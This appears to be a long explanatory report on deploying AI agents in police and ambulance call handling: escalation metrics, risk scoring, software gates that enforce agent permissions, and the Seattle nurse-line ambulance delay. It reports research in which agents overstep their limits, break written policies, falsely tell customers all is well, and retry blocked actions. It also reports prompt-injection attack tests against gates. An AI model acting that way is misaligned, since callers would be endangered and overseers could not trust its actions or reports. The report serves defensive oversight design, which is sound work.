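HEART asks its responders after every call whether they felt safe, and they said yes 99% of the time. They therefore felt unsafe on up to about 250 calls, but requested police on perhaps five. Most of the calls that felt unsafe may have ended well without an officer, but the gap is wide enough that a department should read the notes on them. Tradeoffs also reports that, early on, sceptical officers turned up at HEART's calls without being asked, so responders on those calls had no need to request backup.

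An AI agent's escalation rate is even easier to misread, because the agent has to notice the danger before it can escalate. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 calls an agent keeps turn serious. An agent that notices all 20 escalates 2% of its calls, while one that notices only two escalates 0.2% and looks ten times safer, even though it missed 18 serious calls. A deployer can tell the two agents apart only by following up the cases they did not escalate.

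### What happens after a case closes

Ambulance services have experience of this kind of follow-up because they also settle some cases without taking the patient to hospital. In *secondary telephone triage*, a nurse or paramedic rings a low-priority caller back, asks more questions and may arrange something other than an ambulance. The service can then count how many of those patients call again, go to an emergency department or die within a few days. An agent that closes cases by telephone does a similar job to the nurse or paramedic.

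Swedish researchers have made such counts for a somewhat easier task, in which an ambulance crew examines patients in person and then decides not to take them to hospital. *Suboptimal prehospital decision-making for referral to alternative levels of care* (Magnusson, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies in which about 5–25% of these patients visited an emergency department within 72 hours. Between 1% and 3% of the patients had a time-sensitive condition, such as a stroke.

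One study in the review followed 1,312 patients whom crews had left at home. About 10% went to an emergency department within 72 hours, 1% had a time-sensitive condition, and 1% died within seven days. The researchers judged that going straight to hospital would have changed the outcome for five patients, or 0.4%. Counting every emergency visit as a mistake would therefore give an error rate about 25 times as high as counting only the cases where the outcome would have changed.

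A miss rate, unlike the 1% residual risk above, is calculated among patients who had the serious condition. Of 4,853 patients who turned out to have had a stroke or a brief, stroke-like attack, crews did not take 4% directly to hospital.

The Swedish crews included a registered nurse who could measure blood pressure and see the patient's face. A nurse on the telephone can't do either, and neither can an AI agent, so a deployer's own figures may not be as low.

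A police department can calculate a similar rate by searching for later calls from the same number or address. It should divide by the number of kept cases, because three calls about one party are one case. Many repeat callers will only be reporting that the music is still playing. Others will be people the agent misunderstood, and a few will have emergencies. Staff have to read or listen to the calls to tell them apart. A low repeat rate doesn't necessarily mean the agent is working well, because callers who found it useless may have given up.

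### How dispatchers keep up with waiting cases

A case can change while it sits in a queue. In 2019 Eugene's dispatchers sent CAHOOTS to 17,700 calls, but the teams reached only 15,879 of them. The police department says this is often because someone cancels the call, for example by ringing back to report that the person has left. These were mostly changes for the better, and the centre knew about many of them only because a caller rang, which someone who has had to hide from a neighbour can't easily do.

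Dispatchers therefore don't rely entirely on callers. They ask for updates during the call, which the Center for American Progress describes as part of the call taker's job. After the call, someone can phone the caller back. Civilian responders sometimes do this on the way to the scene, which gives them new information and lets the caller know that help is coming.

Call takers also tell people when to call again. "Call 911 if you hear screaming, fighting or anything breaking" is a better instruction than "Call back if it gets worse", which leaves the judgement to a caller who may already have mistaken an assault for noise. Calling 911 also bypasses the agent that missed the danger the first time.

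If help is late, staff should reassess the case as well as apologise. His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, noted in several 2021–22 force reports that officers sometimes arrived later than the force's target time and that forces didn't always tell victims about the delay. When staff call to explain a delay, they can also ask whether anything has changed, so a force that doesn't call may miss a new danger.

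The upgrade rate among waiting callers also depends on who is counted. Suppose 200 people are waiting, staff ring 50 of them, and five need a higher priority. That is 2.5% of everyone waiting but 10% of those staff reached. If staff chose the 50 at random, about 15 of the other 150 callers probably need an upgrade too. If staff rang the most worrying cases first, few of the others may need one. A centre that records only the 2.5% could conclude that reassessment is hardly worth the effort.

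### Rules for a call in progress

An AI agent can follow similar practices if the deployer turns them into rules. For the loud-music complaint, a department might use these:

| What happens | What follows |
|---|---|
| The caller mentions screaming, a weapon, an injury or a threat | The call goes to a dispatcher at once |
| The caller stops answering | The agent asks once whether the caller is safe; after ten seconds of silence, a dispatcher joins the open line |
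| The call drops before the caller has answered the safety questions, or after any worrying remark | A dispatcher decides whether to ring back or send someone |
| The call has lasted six minutes | The call goes to a dispatcher |
| The complaint has waited 30 minutes | Somebody rings the caller and asks the safety questions again |

The times are examples, and a department should adjust them to its own calls. If most noise complaints take two minutes, one that has taken six is unusual even if the agent can't tell why.

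The mention of screaming is a hard trigger, so the surrounding software, not the language model, should apply it. Nothing the caller says afterwards should cancel it, because "it's stopped now" could mean that the party is over or that someone is unconscious.

Silence is harder to handle. Many callers go quiet because they are looking for an address or talking to someone else in the room, and mobile calls often drop for harmless reasons. But the agent would hear the same silence if the caller had collapsed or could no longer speak safely. Ringing back can be dangerous if the sound reveals where someone is hiding, so a dispatcher who can see the record of the call should decide whether to do it.

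### The lawsuit over a crisis line

A Pennsylvania lawsuit alleges that a suicide crisis line mishandled both an explicit warning and a later silence. WPXI's *Lawsuit accuses 988 Lifeline, care providers of systemic failures* (2026) reports that a widow is suing the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, a 24-hour American hotline, and several mental health care providers over her husband's death. According to the suit, he contacted the line on December 30, 2024, and reached an automated system instead of a trained counsellor. He allegedly said, in response to its prompts, that he had access to the means by which he intended to die.

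The system then connected him with a human counsellor. The suit claims that when he stopped responding, nobody tried to follow up or arranged a welfare check. He was dead by the next day. *Allegheny County, PA, Firefighter Found Dead* (Nicol, 2026) describes a suit that appears to concern the same death. It alleges that after the man had detailed his plan, an AI chatbot asked him about his pain level and a survey.

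These are allegations, and WPXI's report includes no reply from the defendants. It also calls the system "automated" rather than AI, and a fixed questionnaire could just as easily have moved on to its next question. Whether the system used AI matters for deciding who was at fault, but less for designing an agent. Any mention of a plan or of access to the means should end the questionnaire and bring in a counsellor immediately. The alleged failure after the man fell silent happened when a person was handling the case, so a transfer alone would not have prevented it. The counsellor also needs a rule for when someone stops replying.

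### Adding up weak signs

Hard triggers work when a single remark is alarming enough, but some calls become worrying gradually. A caller might hesitate over a question, then say that the neighbours have been shouting all evening, then hear something smash. To catch such calls, an agent can update a risk score each time the caller speaks.

The *cumulative-sum test* is a simple way to decide when the score has risen far enough. The British statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 to detect when a factory's output had gone wrong. It compares how likely each new observation would be before and after a change.

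Suppose a department listens to old recordings and finds that a worrying cue appears in 5% of turns while a case is routine and in 50% of turns after it has turned serious. A cue is then ten times as likely after the change, and a turn without a cue is only about half as likely. The test uses the natural logarithms of these ratios:

- a turn with a cue adds ln(0.50 ÷ 0.05) = 2.30;
- a turn without one subtracts 0.64, because ln(0.50 ÷ 0.95) = −0.64.

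If the score would fall below zero, it stays at zero. The agent escalates when the score reaches a threshold the department has chosen.

The floor at zero stops a long, quiet start from hiding later danger. Without it, ten ordinary turns would bring the score down to −6.4, and reaching a threshold of 4 would then take five cues in a row. With the floor, two in a row are enough, however long the caller has been talking about music.

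The loud-music call could go like this:

| Turn | What the caller does | Cue? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complains about the music | No | 0 |
| 2 | Gives the address | No | 0 |
| 3 | Hesitates, then says that nobody is fighting | Yes | 2.30 |
| 4 | Says that the music started at ten | No | 1.66 |
| 5 | Says that the neighbours have been shouting at each other | Yes | 3.96 |
| 6 | Hears something smash | Yes | 6.27 |

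With a threshold of 4, the agent narrowly misses escalating at turn 5 and escalates at turn 6. With a threshold of 2, it escalates at turn 3 because of a hesitation. If the caller had mentioned screaming at any point, the hard trigger would have sent the call to a dispatcher regardless of the score.

A threshold of 2 fires on any single cue, so it is faster but raises many more false alarms:

| Threshold | Average time to fire after the change | Chance of firing within three turns of the change | Routine ten-turn calls escalated by mistake |
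|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 turns | 88% | 40% |
| 4 | About 5 turns | 38% | About 2% |

Five turns is a long time on a short call. If callers hang up three turns after a fight starts, the test with a threshold of 4 misses most of the fights.

Whether the lower threshold is worth the extra transfers depends on how much worse the department considers a missed serious call than a needless transfer. Suppose 10 calls in 1,000 turn serious, each with three turns left, and the other 990 are routine calls of ten turns. Lowering the threshold from 4 to 2 catches five more serious calls and causes about 370 more needless transfers, or roughly 75 for each additional serious call caught. A department that considers a missed serious call 1,000 times as bad as a needless transfer should choose the lower threshold. However, dispatchers who get about 400 false alarms per 1,000 calls may start dismissing them,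 as Copenhagen's dispatchers often did with the cardiac-arrest alerts.

The calculation assumes that each turn is separate evidence, which isn't quite true. A caller who complains three times about the same shouting gives three cues but only one new fact, so the agent should count repeated remarks once. The 50% figure is also probably unreliable, because a department may have only a few dozen recordings of calls that turned serious partway through. The department could also try 30% and 70% and check whether the test still catches the recorded cases in time.

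The score falls only because the caller keeps talking without giving a cue. But some of the caller's turns just answer questions about spelling or postcodes, and those answers would sound the same during a fight. It would be sensible to subtract points only after turns in which the caller could reasonably have mentioned danger, such as an answer to "What can you hear now?"

### Losing track in a long conversation

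All this depends on the software recognising a cue when it comes, and language models can do worse when information arrives in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code and solving maths problems into fragments, which they gave to 15 models over successive turns. Average performance was 39% lower than when the models got the whole instruction at once. The models often guessed at an answer too early and then relied on it too much. Repeating the earlier fragments at every turn recovered only part of the loss.

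An agent could make the same mistake on the loud-music call. If it classifies the call as a noise complaint at the start, it may treat shouting at minute four as another detail about the noise, whereas a model given the whole transcript at once might classify the call as a fight.

Safeguards can also become less reliable as a conversation goes on, as OpenAI acknowledged about ChatGPT in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). In the company's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

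Extra information can do harm even in a short conversation. For example, adding medical measurements made ChatGPT Health's crisis message disappear. Callers to a non-emergency line also give many extra details, such as house numbers, dates and the history of a dispute over a fence.

These results may not hold for today's agents, because the models that Laban and colleagues tested are well over a year old and none of their tasks was an emergency call. A department could test its own agent by taking a set of written calls and placing the same sign of danger at turn 2, 10 or 20. If the agent catches 95% of the early signs but only 80% of the late ones, it needs a shorter time limit or a better detector.

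The detector can be a separate model that reads each new turn along with a short list of established facts, such as the address and whether anyone is hurt. The facts matter because "it's gone quiet now" is alarming only if there was screaming before. The list can leave out the agent's intake label, which could bias the detector towards treating everything as part of a noise complaint. Before the agent closes a case, the detector can read the whole transcript and classify the call afresh. If the new classification differs from the original label, the case should go to a person.

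## Enforcing the limits in software

Suppose the detector flags the loud-music call, but the agent already has the address, has nothing left to ask and tries to end the call. The deployer has told the language model in its prompt (its written instructions) to hand over any call that may involve danger. The model will usually comply. When it doesn't, the instruction can't stop it from ending the call, because the same model reads the instruction and chooses the next action.

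Enforcing the limits requires a separate program that can block the agent's requests. An agent changes records and ends phone calls by sending other software requests such as "file this report", known as *tool calls*. A program between the agent and the dispatch system can check each tool call and reject any that the department doesn't allow, regardless of the model's reasoning.

### How agents break written rules

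In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured how often an agent breaks a policy in its prompt, using τ²-bench, which simulates conversations between an agent and the customers of an airline or a shop. When the agent ran on Gemma 4, a fairly small open model, 234 of its 353 changes to airline records (66.3%) broke a rule, often because it made the change without the customer's confirmation. The figure falls to 36.8% if one "yes" counts as confirmation of several changes that the agent announced together.

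Such failures are easy to overlook. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran the airline tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and now old OpenAI model. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error. An agent could cancel a booking against the rules and tell the customer that all was well. A wrongly closed noise complaint would be just as easy to miss.

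Users of AI agents describe similar problems. For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts, many from programmers, and found 6,623 reports of an agent not behaving as its user expected. In 13.0% the agent ignored an explicit instruction, in 7.5% it acted outside the task, and in 4.2% it took a consequential step without asking. Only 1.2% were complaints that the agent asked too often. People post about what annoys them, so these shares don't show how common each failure is. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, who expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. A department therefore shouldn't rely on its staff to notice when an agent exceeds its authority.

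### The parts of an enforcement system

The software needs a record of the case's current state, a policy, a gate, a monitor and a log.

Software outside the model has to keep the record of facts that determine what the agent may do, such as whether the caller has answered the safety questions and whether anything suggests danger. NOMOS accepts facts only from the customer's words and from tool results, never from the model's claims. Otherwise an agent that wrongly reported asking about injuries could give itself permission to end the call.

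The policy lists the permitted actions for each state. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks any tool call that no rule covers, for the same reason that a list of permitted cases is safer than a list of forbidden ones. It also lets an organisation set fixed rules that task-specific rules cannot override. A department could set a fixed rule that only a person may cancel a response, then write narrower rules for noise complaints.

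The gate compares each request with the policy and allows or refuses it. It uses no language model, so the same request in the same state always gets the same answer. Yu and colleagues' gate decides in microseconds. But the gate has to cover every route to the dispatch system. An agent that holds the system's password can bypass the gate, so some of the designs in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) have an intermediary hold the passwords.

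The gate's permissions also have to be as specific as the policy. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send a summary to one person, but the agent's credential allows it to send mail to anyone, so the mail service correctly accepts a message to somebody else. On a police line, permission to "update the record" could let an agent lower a call's priority.

The monitor follows the conversation separately from the agent, applies the hard triggers and the risk score, and changes the state when they require it.

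The log records each request, the state at the time, the decision and the policy version. Staff can also use it to replay old calls under new rules. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) supports this use. It checked 2,975 tool calls both afterwards and in a simulated live run, and every decision was the same. Replay shows which requests a new rule would have refused, but not what the agent would have done after a refusal.

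### The loud-music call as a state machine

A *state machine* is a program that is always in one of a few states and changes state only when particular events occur. The one below has two states. Closing a report here means finishing it and ending the call. The complaint stays in the dispatcher's queue, as the department's scope requires.

```
PERMITTED:
    "routine":          ask, add_facts, file_report, close_report, hand_over
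    "possible danger":  ask, add_facts, hand_over

when the agent accepts a call:
    state = "routine"

# Monitor
when the caller speaks, falls silent or drops off the line:
    if a hard trigger fires or risk_score >= 4:
        suspect_danger()

suspect_danger():
    state = "possible danger"
    start a handover, unless one is already under way

# Gate: runs when an action is about to take effect
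when the agent requests an action:
    if the action is close_report and the monitor is behind:
        wait up to 2 seconds for it to catch up
        if it is still behind: suspect_danger()
    if PERMITTED[state] includes the action:
        carry it out
    else:
        refuse and give the reason
        if this is the second refusal: suspect_danger()

# The only way back
when anyone asks to set state to "routine":
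    if a signed-in dispatcher is asking:
        state = "routine"
        risk_score = 0
    else:
        refuse

# Log
after every event:
    write down the time, state, request, decision and policy version
```

The call could then go like this:

| What happens | State | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| The caller answers the safety questions, and the agent files the complaint | Routine | Allows it |
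| The caller mentions screaming | Possible danger | Starts a handover |
| The caller says it has gone quiet, and the agent tries to close the report | Possible danger | Refuses |
| A dispatcher listens, and decides that the neighbours are singing karaoke | Routine | Restores the agent's permissions |
| The agent tries again to close the report | Routine | Allows it |

The software starts the handover itself because an agent that has misread the call might never do so. The two-second wait is there because the agent and the monitor run at the same time, so the agent could ask to close the report just before the monitor has processed the word "screaming".

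A longer gap between approval and action creates the same problem. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose approved order is waiting in a queue when its trading limit shrinks. Shajari's software numbers each version of the agent's authority and rejects any order with an old number. A police agent needs a similar check for any queued action, such as texting the caller that the report is finished.

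### Authority that only a person can widen

The pseudocode follows a rule of *one-way authority*: the agent's permissions may shrink automatically during a case but grow only with a person's approval. If A is the set of actions the agent may take before a change and A′ the set afterwards, the change takes effect automatically only if A′ ⊆ A, meaning every action in A′ was already in A.

Progent applies this rule to office assistants, whose permissions are harder to list in advance. For example, if a user asks an assistant to carry out the tasks in an email, the assistant may at first only search for that email. The email asks for a summary on the messaging service Slack, so a language model proposes adding permission to post there, which needs approval. Once the assistant has found the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name, and the limit takes effect immediately.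 A program called a solver determines whether each proposal widens or narrows the policy, though a police department with two short lists can compare them without one.

In one set of tests, only 6% of Progent's policy updates needed approval, so the rule doesn't have to burden people with many requests. But for their main results, Shi and colleagues had the software approve every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so those results don't show how much a careful human approver would help.

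One-way authority also requires the software to distinguish evidence from permission. Zhou and Zhang argue that a document or a caller can supply facts without having authority to change what the agent may do. So a caller who says "it's stopped now" can't restore the agent's power to close the report.

Shajari's system is less strict. It reduces an agent's authority when conditions worsen and can restore it automatically when they improve, up to a ceiling that a person has set. This may suit trading, where software can measure whether a market has calmed down. It would also work when the police line's speech recognition has a fault, since the software can test whether the fault has gone. It doesn't suit calls that may involve violence, because the only new evidence may come from a caller who can't speak freely.

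Permissions should also end when the reason for granting them ends. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, warns that an agent can hold a permission long after the user's consent has lapsed. Only 72 of the 435 works it covers deal with authority. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) compares several ways to decide when a permission should end. One ends it after any change in the agent's recorded state, even though many changes are harmless. Every sentence of a telephone call changes the record, so a department would do better to list the events that should end a permission and have all permissions expire when the case ends.

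### What sub-agents inherit

An agent may pass part of its work to other agents, called *sub-agents*. The police agent could use one to translate for a Spanish-speaking caller and another to look up an address. Neither needs permission to close a report, and neither should have any permission that the main agent lacks.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes that permissions must narrow at each step along a chain of agents and carry conditions, such as an expiry time, that the software checks whenever an agent acts. The paper contrasts this with the fixed permissions in tokens issued under OAuth, a common standard for letting one application act for a user in another. A sub-agent with such a token could keep closing reports after the main agent had lost the right to do so. The simplest remedy is to give sub-agents no permissions of their own and have the gate look up the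 case's current state whenever one of them makes a request.

A limit on each sub-agent doesn't limit their combined total. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item but sends out two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one, and ends up with two items. On the bank helpline, two sub-agents could each refund a fee up to the limit, paying out twice as much as the bank intended. To prevent this, the software has to reserve part of a shared limit before each refund. It must also keep the reservation if the payment system doesn't reply, because the money may already have been sent.

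A long chain can also lose information. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that each agent may pass on a slightly wrong request without questioning it, as long as the request breaks no obvious rule. If the intake agent tells the next one only that this is a noise complaint, the report of screaming is lost at the first step. Two common technical standards, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, don't solve this. Zhu and Cai (2026) conclude in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that they help agents and tools work together but don't make the delegation trustworthy.

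### What the tests found

Some of these frameworks are still largely proposals. Tomašev and colleagues describe theirs without testing it. Ibrahim and Li offer mathematical proofs and speed tests on artificial data, and Shajari ran scenarios with a simulated broker. NOMOS, Progent, and the gates from Reddy and colleagues have all run with agents doing simulated work. Progent's two tests, AgentDojo and ASB, include malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

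| System | Test | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | Airline | Changes that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| NOMOS | Shop | Changes that broke a rule | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Reddy and colleagues' gates | Airline | Tasks completed correctly | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Progent | AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent | ASB | Attacks that succeeded | 70.3% | 3.9% |

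The airline agent made only a third as many changes with NOMOS as without it, and an agent can avoid breaking rules by doing nothing. But the share of conversations in which the agent completed the task without breaking a rule rose from 32.4% to 47.6%. In the shop, 21 of the 40 remaining violations broke two rules that NOMOS had failed to carry over from the written policy and so could not enforce.

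*SOCpilot* (2026) found a similar improvement when language models planned responses to computer-security incidents. Violations fell almost to zero after a rule-based check, and the plans still covered the tasks. All the violations in its main run involved actions that needed approval, much like the airline agent's skipped confirmations. Closing a case without a required handover is the same kind of mistake, so the result is mildly encouraging for a police department.

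The checks take almost no time, but refusing an action slows the agent down. In *AgentLTL* (2026), models nearly always accepted a refusal based on the order or number of steps. Even so, blocking with a warning added about six tool calls for one model and ten for another. A caller could hear each extra attempt as a pause.

None of these tests involved emergency calls. They measured whether agents followed rules or resisted attacks, so they are good evidence that a gate can stop a forbidden action, but they don't show whether the agent will recognise a serious case.

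### When the recorded state is wrong

Suppose 10 of the calls an agent keeps turn serious, and the monitor detects eight. Without a gate, the agent would still have closed one of those eight, so the gate saves one caller. The two undetected calls are still marked "routine", so the gate lets the agent close them, as designed. In this example, a perfect monitor would save twice as many callers as the gate does.

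A gate on tool calls also does not control what the agent says. NOMOS and Progent both leave this outside their scope, and the gap matters more on a telephone than in a booking system. An agent that may not close a report can still tell the caller that there is nothing more to do, and the caller will hang up. As soon as the state changes, a department's software could play a fixed message asking the caller to stay on the line, and then let the agent ask only approved questions.

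### Harmless steps that add up

A gate that checks one action at a time can approve every step towards a bad result. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's many small actions can together cause severe harm, and that having a person approve each one would defeat the purpose of using an agent. For example, an agent could properly file and close five noise complaints about the same flat in two months, each of which might be routine, even though together they could point to domestic violence.

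Baum and colleagues suggest that people set the agent's rules, values and conditions for escalation in advance, then revise them after reviewing what it did. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't test it. A department could apply the idea by adding earlier calls to the case record and sending a person the third complaint about any address within 30 days. But the department would still have to anticipate that pattern, or find it in a review after someone had been harmed.

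### When refusing does harm

The gate can stop an agent from closing a report, but it can't make a dispatcher pick up. If nobody does, the caller is left with an agent that can no longer take some actions. The "possible danger" state should therefore never remove an action that could bring help, such as transferring the call or recording an address. The handover also needs a time limit and a second destination for calls that nobody answers in time.

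The department has to decide what happens if the gate breaks down. Reddy and colleagues' gates then let the agent's action go ahead, so that faulty software doesn't block legitimate work. Letting the action go ahead is sensible for a transfer but dangerous for closing a report, so the default should depend on the action.

An agent may also keep trying after a refusal. On one airline task, Reddy and colleagues' agent kept trying actions that the gate blocked instead of looking for a permitted solution, and it failed all five attempts. The pseudocode therefore brings in a person at the second refusal.

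Badly written rules can also stop an agent from handling cases it should handle. NOMOS uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules, and one early rule required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the tools for identifying customers, so no conversation could get past that point. Similarly, a police agent required to confirm the address before doing anything else couldn't help a caller who doesn't know where they are. NOMOS's automatic checks catch many such errors, and only 10 of 79 candidate rules for the airline were kept.

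A rule can also work as written and still be wrong. By replaying old conversations, as a department could, Yu and colleagues found a rule during development that refused 95.9% of the calls to a tool in conversations that had otherwise succeeded. Averaging results across all the gates can hide a bad one. In Reddy and colleagues' audit, the cancellation gate was right all 161 times it refused, while the baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42.

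Broad rules tend to raise more false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which general monitoring rules caught about 70% of attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, 990 routine calls would produce about 290 needless transfers.

### How much to leave to the model's judgement

Someone who phones about a parking permit might say, "Sorry, my son is screaming at his video game." A person would carry on with the permit, as a good language model probably would, but a hard trigger on the word "screaming" would send the call to a dispatcher. The argument for relying more on the model is that no list of rules can anticipate everything people say, and rules that made sense for a weak model may hold back a strong one. Reddy and colleagues accept that their gates can't apply policies that require human judgement or legal interpretation.

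A second model can supply some of that judgement. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), it reads the conversation before the agent makes a change. It blocked changes about half as often as fixed rules written in code, which is an improvement only if the additional blocks by the fixed rules were mistakes. It also added 3–13% more conversational turns, compared with 19–28% for the fixed rules.

Models that check other models also make errors. Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 159 of their agent's actions, and it disagreed with their rule-based checker on 77. Many disagreements were about how to read the policy, but in 30 the model got the facts wrong. For example, it judged that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour deadline. The rule-based checker was wrong in three. Yu and colleagues' own version of PolicyGuard also made the simulated conversations take 74% longer on average.

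The evidence so far suggests that better models don't remove the need for a gate either. Reddy and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, and their gates still intervened in 43 of 250 attempts. With the gates, its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though they didn't repeat that experiment. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may break fewer rules. If so, a correct gate will seldom refuse anything and keeping it will have almost no downside, but a faulty gate will do relatively more harm because a larger share of its refusals will be mistakes.

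Among users in Mittal and colleagues' survey who had experienced a failure, changing the instructions was the most common lasting remedy, at 36%. When the agent had overstepped its authority, though, users tended to change its permissions. That seems right for a police line, because a new instruction would depend on the same model that failed to follow the old one.

One-way authority lets the agent hand over a call it judges may be serious even if no trigger has fired, as it could with the delivery driver who hasn't moved for two hours. Once a trigger has fired, the agent can't keep the call because it decides the screaming came from a video game. A dispatcher will therefore spend a minute on each harmless call that sets off the trigger. If the log contains many such calls, the department can rewrite the trigger and test the new version on old recordings, including those in which somebody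 really was screaming for help.

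## Handing a case to a person without losing it

When the monitor suspects danger on the loud-music call, the software starts a handover. A dispatcher then has to pick up, learn what the caller said and take charge of the case, and any of these steps can fail. The call may wait in a queue while the fight goes on. The dispatcher may see only "noise complaint" and nothing about screaming. Or the agent's software may mark the call as transferred while the dispatcher assumes the agent is still handling it, so nobody is in charge of it.

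Responsibility is the easiest of these to overlook, because a transfer can look complete to everyone involved. In a Seattle case, one caller suffered all three losses in a single night.

### A ten-hour wait in Seattle

In February 2022 the Seattle Fire Department, which handles the city's medical 911 calls, began transferring callers with minor problems to nurses at a call centre near Dallas. The parent company of American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, runs this nurse line. A nurse can arrange a video appointment, send a car to take the caller to a clinic, or order an AMR ambulance.

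Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old retired assistant who lived alone, called 911 on April 8, 2022. The Seattle Times reporter Daniel Beekman, in *10-hour ambulance delay puts Seattle’s 911 call triage under scrutiny*, pieced together what followed from recordings and court documents:

| Time | What Hogan said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 4:18 pm | Her arthritic knees hurt so much that she could not get up | A fire department dispatcher transferred her to a nurse, who ordered an ambulance and recommended care within four hours |
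| 4:26 pm | She could not reach her door to unlock it | An AMR dispatcher said that the ambulance would come as soon as it could |
| 4:55 pm | She was in too much pain to wait | AMR quoted three to four hours; the fire department dispatcher suggested a cab, which she could not have got into |
| 5:25 pm | She had congestive heart failure, and asked whether that raised her priority | The dispatcher said "We're not going to play that game" and told her to stop calling |
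| 8:28 pm | She was still in pain | AMR said that it would take another 60 to 90 minutes |
| 2:29 am | She did not answer | AMR left a message that an ambulance was on its way |

Hogan lived on the seventh floor, and at night visitors needed a resident to let them into the lobby. The crew left three minutes after reaching her building and recorded "patient not found", and nobody found her body for six weeks.

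It isn't clear that the wait killed her. The medical examiner gave the cause as probable heart disease and the date of death as April 9, but someone made calls from her phone on April 10, and there was no autopsy. The case is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous the delay was, but much better evidence about how a transfer can lose track of a patient.

Most of what went wrong came after the decision to send a caller with knee pain to a nurse, and that decision was not an obvious mistake. The nurse never asked about Hogan's medical history, which included a heart attack. An hour later, Hogan mentioned her heart failure to a fire department dispatcher. Callers had no way to update the nurse directly. The dispatcher could have sent her back to the nurse line or asked more questions, but he treated the remark as an attempt to jump the queue.

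By then nobody was clearly in charge of her. The nurse had ordered the ambulance and moved on, the fire department's dispatchers said they couldn't speed it up, and AMR had no ambulance free. Three dozen patients who called 911 after Hogan and did not go through the nurse line got AMR ambulances before hers set out. Some of them were probably sicker than she seemed, but no one reassessed her.

The contract allowed the delay. AMR used to have to reach less urgent callers within an hour at least 90% of the time, and it incurred almost $1.4 million in penalties for late ambulances in 2021. A 2022 amendment exempted ambulances ordered by nurses from any time limit, and the city stopped tracking how long they took.

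The fire department and AMR say the nurse line works as intended, by keeping ambulances free for people who need them urgently. AMR says more than a quarter of transferred callers avoid a hospital visit. Nurses still sent 59% of callers to hospital by ambulance in 2024, and another 14% by ride-share car. AMR no longer pays late penalties in Seattle, which it attributes to the nurse line and better recruitment. Some of that improvement could come from the exemption, which took more than 4,600 rides out of the count in 2025.

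### The AI prompts that came later

AI had no part in Hogan's case. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that the fire department started using live AI prompts in December 2023, twenty months after her calls. Software from the Danish company Corti listens to every medical 911 call. When it rates a call as suitable for the nurse line, it shows the dispatcher a message suggesting a transfer.

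Assistant Chief Chris Lombard's defence is that the dispatcher "still has the ultimate authority" and faces no penalty for ignoring a prompt. This does distinguish the prompts from an AI agent that keeps or closes cases itself, but they still seem to influence dispatchers. In a Corti news release, Michael Sayre, the department's medical director, credited the prompts with a 50% increase in transfers to the nurse line, which the department later corrected to 32%. Copenhagen's dispatchers, by contrast, often ignored the cardiac-arrest alerts on their screens.

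A 32% increase could mean that dispatchers had been too cautious and now send more people to the right place. It could also mean that they now transfer people who need an ambulance. To tell which, the department would have to know what happened to the callers, and it doesn't track how long those who need an ambulance wait for one. Lombard told Beekman that the department had no figures to share on whether the AI had improved outcomes. Sayre had also hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent with one another, but he acknowledged that they hadn't. Even so, he said in 2025 that the next step was to turn the system on for more serious calls.

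The department used the prompts for more than two years without telling callers or holding a public review. Reading a notice at the start of every 911 call would delay people in an emergency, but the department could have described the software on its website.

The city has since published the Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), which covers a trial of a different Corti product, an app that transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients. Crews tell patients about the app before using it, patients can refuse, and a crew member checks the transcript and the notes the software draws from it. The assessment doesn't cover the triage prompts, and these safeguards don't apply to them, although a bad prompt could affect whether an ambulance comes at all.

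### Who was responsible after the transfer

Lisa Herbold, who chaired the city council's public safety committee when the contract changed in 2022, and Tim Burgess, a former deputy mayor, said they had not known that the change meant the city would stop tracking some waits, according to Beekman's *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight*. Herbold said she would have objected.

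Hogan's estate sued the city and AMR. The judge refused to dismiss the case, found that the city had owed Hogan a duty of care, and left open whether it was responsible for what its contractor did. Beekman's *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman’s 10-hour ambulance wait* reports that in the summer of 2026 the estate dropped its claim against the city and, a few hours later, settled with AMR on confidential terms. Washington law would have required the city to disclose any settlement it made. No jury decided whether the wait had contributed to Hogan's death.

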